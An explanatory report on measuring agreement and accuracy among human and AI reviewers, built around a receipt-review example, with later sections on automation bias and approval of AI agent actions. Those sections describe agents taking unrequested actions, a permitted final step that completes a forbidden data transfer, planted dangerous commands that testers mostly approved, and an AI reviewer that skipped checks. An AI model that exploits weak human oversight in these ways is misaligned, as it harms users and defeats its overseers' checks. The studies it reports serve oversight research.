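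*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects that the p_e in AC1 is really an expected rate of disagreement. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more lopsided, and it can be high even when reviewers' decisions are unrelated. In the paper's example, two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and never agree on a negative, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. At the receipt table's 6% rejection rate, two reviewers who rejected receipts independently and at random would have an AC1 of 0.87, so the observed 0.91 is much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

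One argument for AC1 is that it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did in simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner. Kappa also fails when one annotator gives every item the same label. This made it 0.000 for some tasks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. If both annotators give every item that same label, kappa is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) explains. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, Bangdiwala's own B, which is 0.91 for the receipt table.

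Menzner and Leidner treat the coefficients as measures of different things and advise choosing the main one in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result. They would report it with percent agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one other coefficient. For a service whose main aim is to catch invalid claims, specific agreement on "invalid" is probably the most useful addition, because it measures agreement on the decisions that matter and doesn't require assumptions about how often reviewers would agree by chance.

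### Cut-offs for a "good" score

Many reports describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21–0.40), "moderate" (0.41–0.60) and "substantial" (0.61–0.80) to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. Other scales use different boundaries. Users of Krippendorff's alpha often require 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

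The prevalence effect alone makes a universal cut-off hard to defend. The Landis and Koch scale rates agreement between the two reviewers with 95% accuracy as "almost perfect" in a balanced queue but "slight" when 1% of receipts are invalid. The rating can also depend on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") on the same data. Vach and Gerke argue that the scale should never be applied to AC1, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, still uses it to call an AC1 of 0.879 "substantial to near-perfect".

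A threshold is more defensible when it is based on the consequences of inconsistency. The receipt service could ask how many employees a day would get a different decision from another reviewer, and how many it is willing to accept.

### A recent audit with low kappa

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) is a set of 5,000 synthetic messages for testing whether privacy tools notice details that reveal something private only in combination. For example, "a juice box by the bed" and "carb grams listed" together suggest that someone has diabetes. AI judges first screened the messages. Four of the paper's authors then audited 400 that had passed, with two people checking each message against the same list of requirements.

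The two reviewers both passed 242 messages, both failed 38 and disagreed on 120. Agreement was 70.0%, kappa was 0.198 and AC1 was 0.52. Specific agreement was 80.1% on passes and 38.8% on failures. Prevalence explains only part of the low kappa. The paper attributes the low value to prevalence because three quarters of the reviews were passes, but 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.40 even if passes and failures were equally common.

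Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in strictness. One reviewer passed 109 of 200 messages and another passed 192 of 200. In 107 of the 120 splits, the stricter of the two reviewers failed the message. The most disputed requirement was that the details, taken together, reveal the private fact. Reviewers split on this for 111 of the 349 messages where it applied, which suggests that they had different ideas of how much evidence was enough.

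Agreement on another requirement, that no single detail should give the fact away, was 98.3%, with an AC1 of 0.98 and a kappa of −0.005. Hardly anyone recorded a failure, so the audit gives little evidence on whether two reviewers would recognise the same failure.

These labels were also not fully blind. Reviewers judged each message alone, then saw the AI judges' verdicts and could revise their own. The paper argues that reviewers did not defer to the AI, because in 802 of the 809 cases where they disagreed with its majority verdict, they had failed something the AI had passed. This is weak evidence, because the AI judges had already accepted every message in the sample, which left little room for disagreement in the other direction. A better test would compare reviewers' labels before and after they saw the AI verdicts.

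### Confidence intervals and sample size

An agreement score from a sample needs a margin of error. For percent agreement, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p_o ± 1.96 × √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n),

where n is the number of items that two people reviewed. For 92% agreement on 1,000 receipts, the interval is 90.3% to 93.7%. On 100 receipts, it would be roughly 87% to 97%.

The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval for kappa or alpha. A computer draws 1,000 receipts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the receipt table, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.40 for kappa, and the bootstrap should give a similar one. The interval is wide because only 100 of the 1,000 receipts received an "invalid" label from anyone. Specific agreement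 on "invalid" depends only on those 100, and its interval is about 24% to 45%.

Kappa can be almost uninformative when samples are small. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) reports kappa for three pairs of coders, with 40 articles per pair. One pair had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which runs from "slight" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Pooling all 120 articles gave a kappa of 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85.

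The number of double-reviewed items a slice needs depends on the score and the precision required. The figures below assume agreement of about 92%.

| Aim | Items needed in the slice |
|---|---:|
| Percent agreement to within 5 points | 114 |
| Percent agreement to within 3 points | 315 |
| Kappa to within 0.10, with balanced labels | 114 |
| Kappa to within 0.10, with 6% invalid | about 1,280 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 86% | about 420 before and 420 after |

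If the service double-reviews one in ten of its 300 daily Spanish queue items, it collects 30 a day. At that rate, it would have a rough figure for percent agreement after four working days, but a usable kappa only after 43. Some studies use far fewer items because their aim is narrower. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee replacements, took its sample size of 59 from a published table for testing kappa against a value of 0.50.

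All of these calculations treat the items as independent and the reviewers as fixed. If only two people did the double reviews, a narrow interval describes those two people and may not hold for the rest of the team. It is better to spread the same number of double reviews over many pairs of reviewers.

### When disagreement is legitimate

James, citing a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank, notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity or differences in interpretation instead of poor data. Two people may read a joke differently, or disagree about whether a post is offensive, without either making a mistake. Menzner and Leidner give the example of genre, where different sets of labels can be equally defensible.

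On this view, taking a majority vote discards information. If three of five reviewers call a post offensive, "60% offensive" describes the result better than "offensive" does. James describes research that trains models on such "soft labels", or that estimates each annotator's habits separately from the difficulty of the item. Soft labels also keep minority views, which a majority vote discards.

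A review process has to act, so its operating rule needs to give one answer even where the question has several defensible ones. If three of five reviewers think a $90 dinner was "reasonable", the receipt service can't pay 60% of the claim. Employees with identical claims can also fairly expect the same result, whoever reviews them.

The two positions are compatible if the team stores every reviewer's label and makes the final decision separately. The team can then use the spread of labels to see where the policy leaves room for judgment. If reviewers keep disagreeing about dinners, the employer can set a limit, ask a manager to decide such cases, or accept some inconsistency. If they disagree about whether a printed total is 48.50 or 45.80, someone has misread it, so the disagreement doesn't reflect a difference of opinion that should be preserved.

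A rule that rejects every meal claim above $50 would bring agreement close to 100%, but it would also refuse many justified claims. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do so by pushing people towards superficial judgments. A team that treats agreement as a target could therefore make its decisions worse.

### What a fall in agreement can indicate

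If agreement at the receipt service drops from 92% to 86%, reviewers disagree on 140 of 1,000 receipts instead of 80. A fall in kappa alone might only mean that invalid receipts had become rarer, but a fall this large in percent agreement needs another explanation. The team can most easily understand the 60 extra disagreements by sorting them by reviewer, receipt type and disputed guideline.

Sorting disagreements by person can reveal a reviewer who diverges from the rest. If ten people share the double reviews equally, each takes part in 200 of the 1,000. If one person accounts for all the extra disagreements, that person's disagreement rate rises from 8% to 38%, while the rate on the other 800 receipts stays at 8%. That person may still be right, for instance if no one else has read a new rule. Results from a few pairs can also mislead. In the Polish study, the first and second coders agreed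 on only 75% of their shared articles, but each agreed with the third on more than 90%. Neither looks like an outlier, so the articles those two shared may have been harder, or the result may be chance.

When a guideline is unclear, reviewers across the whole team tend to disagree, mostly about one rule. If a new policy allows alcohol "with a client meal", some reviewers may accept a bar bill and others may insist on food. The team can check whether the wording is at fault by giving reviewers older receipts that include alcohol. If they disagree on those too, the wording is the likely problem, and Menzner and Leidner recommend adding examples and counterexamples to the guidelines.

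A new kind of item produces a different pattern. If a payment app starts issuing receipts that don't list individual purchases, reviewers will disagree about those receipts but agree as often as before on everything else, including older receipts they see again. The guideline may have been clear until reviewers encountered a kind of receipt its author had not anticipated.

Giving reviewers some of their own earlier receipts again a few weeks later, without telling them, also helps. The scintigraphy study similarly compared each reader's first and second readings. Reviewers who contradict themselves are probably guessing or losing concentration. Those who repeat their own answers but differ from their colleagues are more likely to be applying different versions of the rule, and discussing the disputed receipts should help more than a reminder to be careful.

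## How accurate are the reviewers' own labels?

Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. If a trainer wrongly tells the team that a restaurant's service charge is a tip, and the policy excludes tips, the reviewers will all reject the same valid claims, in perfect agreement. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a paper on labelling in education, describes research that found this risk particularly among annotators who shared a bias or lacked subject knowledge.

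Shared errors also make extra opinions less valuable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of nine judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

9/(1 + 8φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. For independent judges of similar accuracy, the figure would be 99.99%. These numbers describe AI models and may not carry over to people, but human reviewers also share training, guidelines and a screen layout.

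Asking another person to confirm a label may therefore add little. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system that treats confirmations as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the reviewers share a persistent bias. Under some conditions, asking for a new label resolves the question when repeated checks of the existing label can't.

### Expert audits and gold items

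The most direct test of accuracy is for an expert to relabel a sample without seeing the reviewers' answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 test items that crowd workers had labelled. The expert agreed with individual workers more (average kappa 0.65) than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). One would expect this if the workers and the expert shared a standard and the workers made separate mistakes, although one expert can also have blind spots.

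When invalid receipts are rare, an audit has to check many approvals to estimate accurately how many invalid receipts the reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of invalid receipts and wrongly reject 4% of valid ones. Out of 1,000 receipts, 50 of them invalid, they reject 73 (35 correctly) and approve 927, including 15 that they should have rejected. An expert can easily check all 73 rejections. But a random sample of 100 approvals will contain only one or two of the missed receipts on average, and each one found represents about nine among all the approvals. Finding one would give an estimated true-positive rate of 79%, while finding three would give 56%.

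Gold items, which have a known reference label and which the team places in the queue unannounced, avoid this problem because the team can supply as many invalid receipts as it needs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used this method in breast-cancer screening. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a test session, they missed 12%.

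Cancer was present in about 1% of cases in the clinic and 50% in the test session. The settings differed in other ways too, but the result fits a large body of research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", which raises misses and usually lowers false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change. Small studies may have exaggerated the effect, but a separate exam in which half the receipts are invalid would still probably overstate reviewers' accuracy. It is better to mix gold items into the normal queue at a rate that keeps invalid receipts rare.

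The drawback is that individual reviewers' scores take a long time to become reliable. Estimating a true-positive rate of 70% to within 10 points takes about 81 invalid gold items, so a reviewer who gets one each working day would need nearly four months. The radiologists each saw about eight inserted cases, so the study scored the practice as a whole.

Gold items can also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback improved detection in the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added trials. Gold receipts with altered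 totals might therefore make reviewers better at spotting altered totals but not duplicate claims, and their gold score would then overstate their general accuracy. Such trials are also not a sure way to reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Inferring error rates from overlapping labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without reference labels. Their application was errors in patient records, but the method works wherever several people label the same items:

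1. Guess the correct label for each receipt, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each reviewer rejects valid and invalid receipts.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each receipt is invalid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities instead of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to accurate reviewers. Suppose 5% of receipts are invalid, and reviewers A and B each have a true-positive rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.04. Reviewer C is better, with rates of 0.95 and 0.01. If A and B reject a receipt and C approves it, the odds that it is invalid are

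(0.05/0.95) × (0.70/0.04) × (0.70/0.04) × (0.05/0.99) = 0.81,

which is a probability of 45%. A majority vote would reject the claim, while this calculation narrowly favours paying it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the method does better than majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error.

With three reviewers, the method can work from their pattern of agreement, without reference labels. Two possible labels give eight combinations of votes, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. That matches the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the team needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two AI labellers,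 started the calculation from 400 human reference labels. Even with three reviewers, the data would fit equally well if "valid" and "invalid" were swapped and everyone was usually wrong, so the team must assume that reviewers are mostly right.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two further assumptions: each person's error rates stay constant, and people's errors are independent once the true label is known. Tiredness violates the first by changing a person's error rates, and a blurred photograph violates the second by making everyone more likely to err. An extension called GLAD estimates each item's difficulty, which helps with blurred photographs but does not reveal a mistaken belief that the whole team shares.

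The independence assumption can change a decision. Suppose all three reviewers have rates of 0.70 and 0.04, and A and B reject a receipt that C approves. If their errors are independent, the probability that the receipt is invalid is 83%. But if A and B learned the policy from the same colleague and always give the same answer, their two rejections count as one, and the probability is 22%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three AI judges, in which a method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label even when it has each judge's correct error rates.

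In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method is therefore most useful for finding a reviewer who differs from the rest, while finding a mistake that all reviewers make requires an outside reference.

### Net detection rate

Reviewers' errors distort the overall rates that a team reports. Let x be the true share of invalid receipts. Reviewers reject a share TPR of the invalid ones and a share FPR of the valid ones, so the share they reject in total is

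observed rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x.

The difference TPR − FPR is the net detection rate, also called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect reviewers, 0 for reviewers whose labels carry no information, and negative for reviewers who reject valid receipts at a higher rate than invalid ones.

If reviewers reject 70% of invalid receipts (the TPR) and 4% of valid ones (the FPR), the net detection rate is the difference, 0.66. When 5% of receipts are invalid, reviewers reject 0.04 + 0.66 × 0.05, or 7.3%, of all receipts. When 10% are invalid, they reject 10.6%. The dashboard overstates the share of invalid receipts both times, but it shows a rise of 3.3 points when the real rise was 5. As long as the error rates stay the same, any change in that share will appear at 66% of its size.

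Luo and Gao point out that agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time and have a net detection rate of 0. If they start checking properly, reach the rates above and make errors independently, their agreement at 5% prevalence falls to 91% while their net detection rate rises to 0.66.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing AI judges by net detection rate or by balanced accuracy, which ranks them identically. It compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, but A had the higher net detection rate, 0.61 against 0.49, so A would show more of a real change in the violation rate. However, net detection rate doesn't account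 for how serious each kind of error is. For deciding individual cases, a team might reasonably prefer B, since A's 16 extra detections came with 64 extra false alarms.

### Correcting the observed rate

A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can rearrange the equation to estimate the true share:

estimated prevalence = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

An observed 10.6% gives (0.106 − 0.04)/0.66, or 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening.

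In practice, the error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁]/(TPR − FPR)².

Here p is the observed rate among n reviewed receipts, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of valid and invalid gold items. If reviewers label 1,000 random receipts and the team has 200 valid and 100 invalid gold items, the 95% interval around 10% runs from about 5% to 15%. If the reviewers' error rates were known exactly, it would run from 7% to 13%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because most receipts are valid. The team should have about three valid gold items for every invalid one, according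 to Lee and colleagues' allocation formula.

The correction fails when error rates change after the team measures them. Suppose reviewers misunderstand a new rule and their false-positive rate rises from 0.04 to 0.06. If 5% of receipts are still invalid, reviewers now reject 9.2%. A team that corrects this figure with the old error rates would estimate that 7.9% are invalid and wrongly conclude that the share had risen from 5%.

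Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains valid when prevalence changes, provided that error rates do not. This assumption is more plausible for an AI judge that treats each item separately than for people, whose error rates depend on prevalence. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists had a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 27% in a test session, compared with 70% and 20% in the clinic, although the difference in false positives could be due to chance. At 1% prevalence, radiologists with the clinic rates would label 20.5% of cases positive. Correcting that figure with the test-session rates would give an impossible prevalence of −11%.

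Comparisons between groups are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used an AI judge to compare two language models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's net detection rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and the correction magnified this mismatch by dividing by a small number. PPI++ starts from each group's reference labels and uses the judge's labels only to refine the result. It correctly put the more accurate model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

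The receipt service should therefore measure error rates separately for each group it wants to compare, and again after guidelines or staff change. In other settings, people often assume the rates are constant for practical reasons. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on 164 pairs of review items, used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation.

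### Repeated audits at Meta

Luo and Gao describe in detail what audits can find in a working review system. In Meta's review loop, described earlier, an AI judge and a human reviewer label conversations independently. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions that settle disagreements between the two, and a smaller group of experts can overrule these annotators.

The audits measured how well the judge detected two kinds of failure by business chatbots: model-capability gaps, where the chatbot could have helped but did not, and knowledge-coverage gaps, where the business had not supplied the necessary information. The human benchmark was the "human co-pilot" in the last row, which combines human review with the judge.

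| Net detection rate | Model-capability gaps | Knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Judge, second audit | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Judge, third audit | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Judge, last audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human co-pilot, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

By the first audit, the judge had been in production for more than a year, and measures of its separate components looked acceptable. But it detected model-capability gaps no better than chance, so its output would have barely changed if the chatbot had improved. At the last audit's rate of 0.550, a real 10-point fall in these gaps would have appeared as a 5.5-point fall.

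The task-completion comparison described earlier also covered a second chatbot, where combined review had a similar advantage. The net detection rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Chatbot and reviewer | Precision | Recall | Net detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First: judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| First: human alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 0.38 |
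| First: combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 0.62 |
| Second: judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 0.46 |
| Second: human alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 0.35 |
| Second: combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 0.57 |

For the first chatbot, the judge and the human were about equally informative but made different errors, which is when combining them should help most. But the results have no confidence intervals, and the samples may have been small. The first chatbot's percentages exactly match 78 conversations with 26 completed tasks, though a multiple of those numbers would also fit. If there were only 78 conversations, combined review found just one more completed task than the human alone but reduced false alarms from 18 to 8.

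The same programme tested human reviewers with gold items every two weeks and moved reviewers between tasks more than 70 times as a result. The team investigated when measured accuracy dropped below the required level, after which recall for failed conversations recovered from 0.58 to 0.80 on one product and recall for knowledge gaps from 0.24 to 0.81 on another. Luo and Gao do not attribute the recoveries to any one remedy, such as retraining reviewers. Some improvement is likely after any unusually bad reading, even without a remedy.

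In a continuous series for one chatbot in one locale, the judge's net detection rate rose by between 0.17 and 0.55 over four and a half months, depending on the measure, and the human reviewers' rate rose by between 0.11 and 0.16. Guidelines, judge versions, reviewer training and audit samples all changed during that time, so the gains can't be traced to any one change. Over the next ten weeks, both rates were mostly flat, though the judge's rate on knowledge coverage fell by 0.07.

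After that, the human reviewers' labels matched the audit reference on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. A team that sees this result should check whether its auditors can see the reviewers' answers, or whether the system copies them into the reference. The evidence comes from a single organisation, and experts revised some of the reference labels during the study.

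### What to do with a settled disagreement

In Meta's system, after an expert settles a disagreement between a reviewer and the model, the team can correct the label, revise the guideline or improve the judge.

If the receipt service's model rejects a claim because the bill includes excluded alcohol, and the reviewer misses that line and approves the claim, the team should correct the reviewer's label. It should also check whether the reviewer often makes this mistake, since one oversight doesn't justify retraining the reviewer. If the reviewer was right and the model misread 48.50 as 485.00, the model needs fixing, and the team can add the receipt to the examples it uses to test the next version.

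When a dispute arises because the rule about alcohol "with a client meal" is vague, both answers may be reasonable. The team should revise the guideline and then update the model to match, because correcting the reviewer or retraining the model on the expert's answer would settle that one receipt but leave the next reviewer to guess. The team also needs to recheck any gold items that involve alcohol, or it will mark reviewers wrong for following the new rule.

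## How can a team tell checking from routine approval?

In the receipt service's ordinary queue, reviewers see the model's decision before making their own. A reviewer who reads the receipt and agrees leaves the same verdict in the log as one who clicks "confirm" without looking. To tell them apart, the team needs more evidence, such as the model's measured error rate or how often reviewers catch errors the team planted.

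### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a reviewer makes the first kind of error by rejecting a valid claim because the model did, and the second by missing a forged total because the model didn't flag it.

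Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The gap within each group includes any benefit from right suggestions, so it may overstate the harm from wrong ones.

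The effort of making a correction can also affect how often reviewers make one. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, some people had to supply the right answer whenever they marked an AI label as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more of the AI's errors than people who only had to mark the label. But they also changed fewer correct labels, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Extra effort may lower the correction rate without making decisions worse overall.

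Some of the evidence probably exaggerates automation bias among professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing familiar work found much weaker effects or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. An employee whose manager mainly rewards speed may have no incentive either.

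### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

The correction rate depends on both the model and the reviewer:

correction rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Here e is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Very different values can produce the same result. The table shows three ways reviewers could approve 97% of the 1,500 receipts in the daily queue.

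| | Model errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions changed | Errors approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent model, careful reviewers | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, inattentive reviewers | 225 | 45 | 0 | 180 |
| Weaker model, 3% of decisions changed at random | 225 | 7 | 38 | 218 |

A measured error rate rules out some of these possibilities. Suppose experts check a random sample of the queue without seeing the model's answers and find that 15% of the model's decisions are wrong. Reviewers who change only 3% can then have caught at most one error in five. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the measured machine error rate. At the receipt service, a 3% override rate would be a warning even before an audit. The queue contains only decisions with confidence below 0.90, so more than 10% of them should be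 wrong if the scores are well calibrated.

Reviewers can correct decisions at the same rate as the model makes errors and still change the wrong ones. Seeded errors test for this directly. If reviewers approve 97% of ordinary decisions but catch 90% of the seeded errors, the model is probably very good. If they catch only 20%, the team can learn little about the model from the high approval rate.

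### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks users to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. But users could read both carefully and still reject far more plans, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands, while a plan proposes an approach that users may disagree with.

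An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an approval rate of 93%. The higher figure could mean that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, that users paid less attention, or that the more selective users had stopped using manual approval.

Anthropic's test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

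The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with testers paying less attention as a session goes on. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve from the start.

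Anthropic was justifying its replacement of most prompts with the classifier by default. The testers also had little to lose if a command damaged a test environment, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this test for either the testers or the classifier, so readers cannot calculate a net detection rate. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

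The results are strong evidence that a person's approval can add very little protection. They don't show that careful review is useless, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Other reasons for approving a bad action

Even an attentive reviewer can lack the necessary information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless.

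Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four different screens and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the original restriction, the exact action and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a screen that linked the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between this screen and the log could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the linked evidence. Between those two screens, the net detection rate, as used for the receipt reviewers, rose from 0.37 to 0.62.

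Some logged approvals involve no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to problems in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A team should exclude automatic approvals from its approval rate and test whether the screen shows reviewers enough to decide.

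Giving people more control in advance doesn't necessarily help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved every action individually, and a second had an AI reviewer that referred doubtful actions to them. A third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

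People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved each action and 53.9% for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than the individual-approval group, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1. The difference between the rule-writing and AI-reviewer groups was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people only for the rule-writing group. Among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gap between rule-writing and individual approval was 25.0 points.

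The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Not all of these approvals were careless, because someone may want a $12 insurance policy that the task never mentioned. But participants also approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants reported similarly high control under all three arrangements, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in protection.

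### Whether reviewers look at the evidence

A log of what reviewers open can help a team tell whether a reviewer failed to look at the evidence or failed to understand it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and some briefs had a seeded error. The model could look up one line of a filing at a time, so it needed nine lookups to check every figure.

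When Lijo correctly told the model reviewing the briefs that 30% of them contained an error, it caught every error. When he told it that the error rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 9 of the 40 briefs. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Across the three versions of the test, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where it had not looked up such a line.

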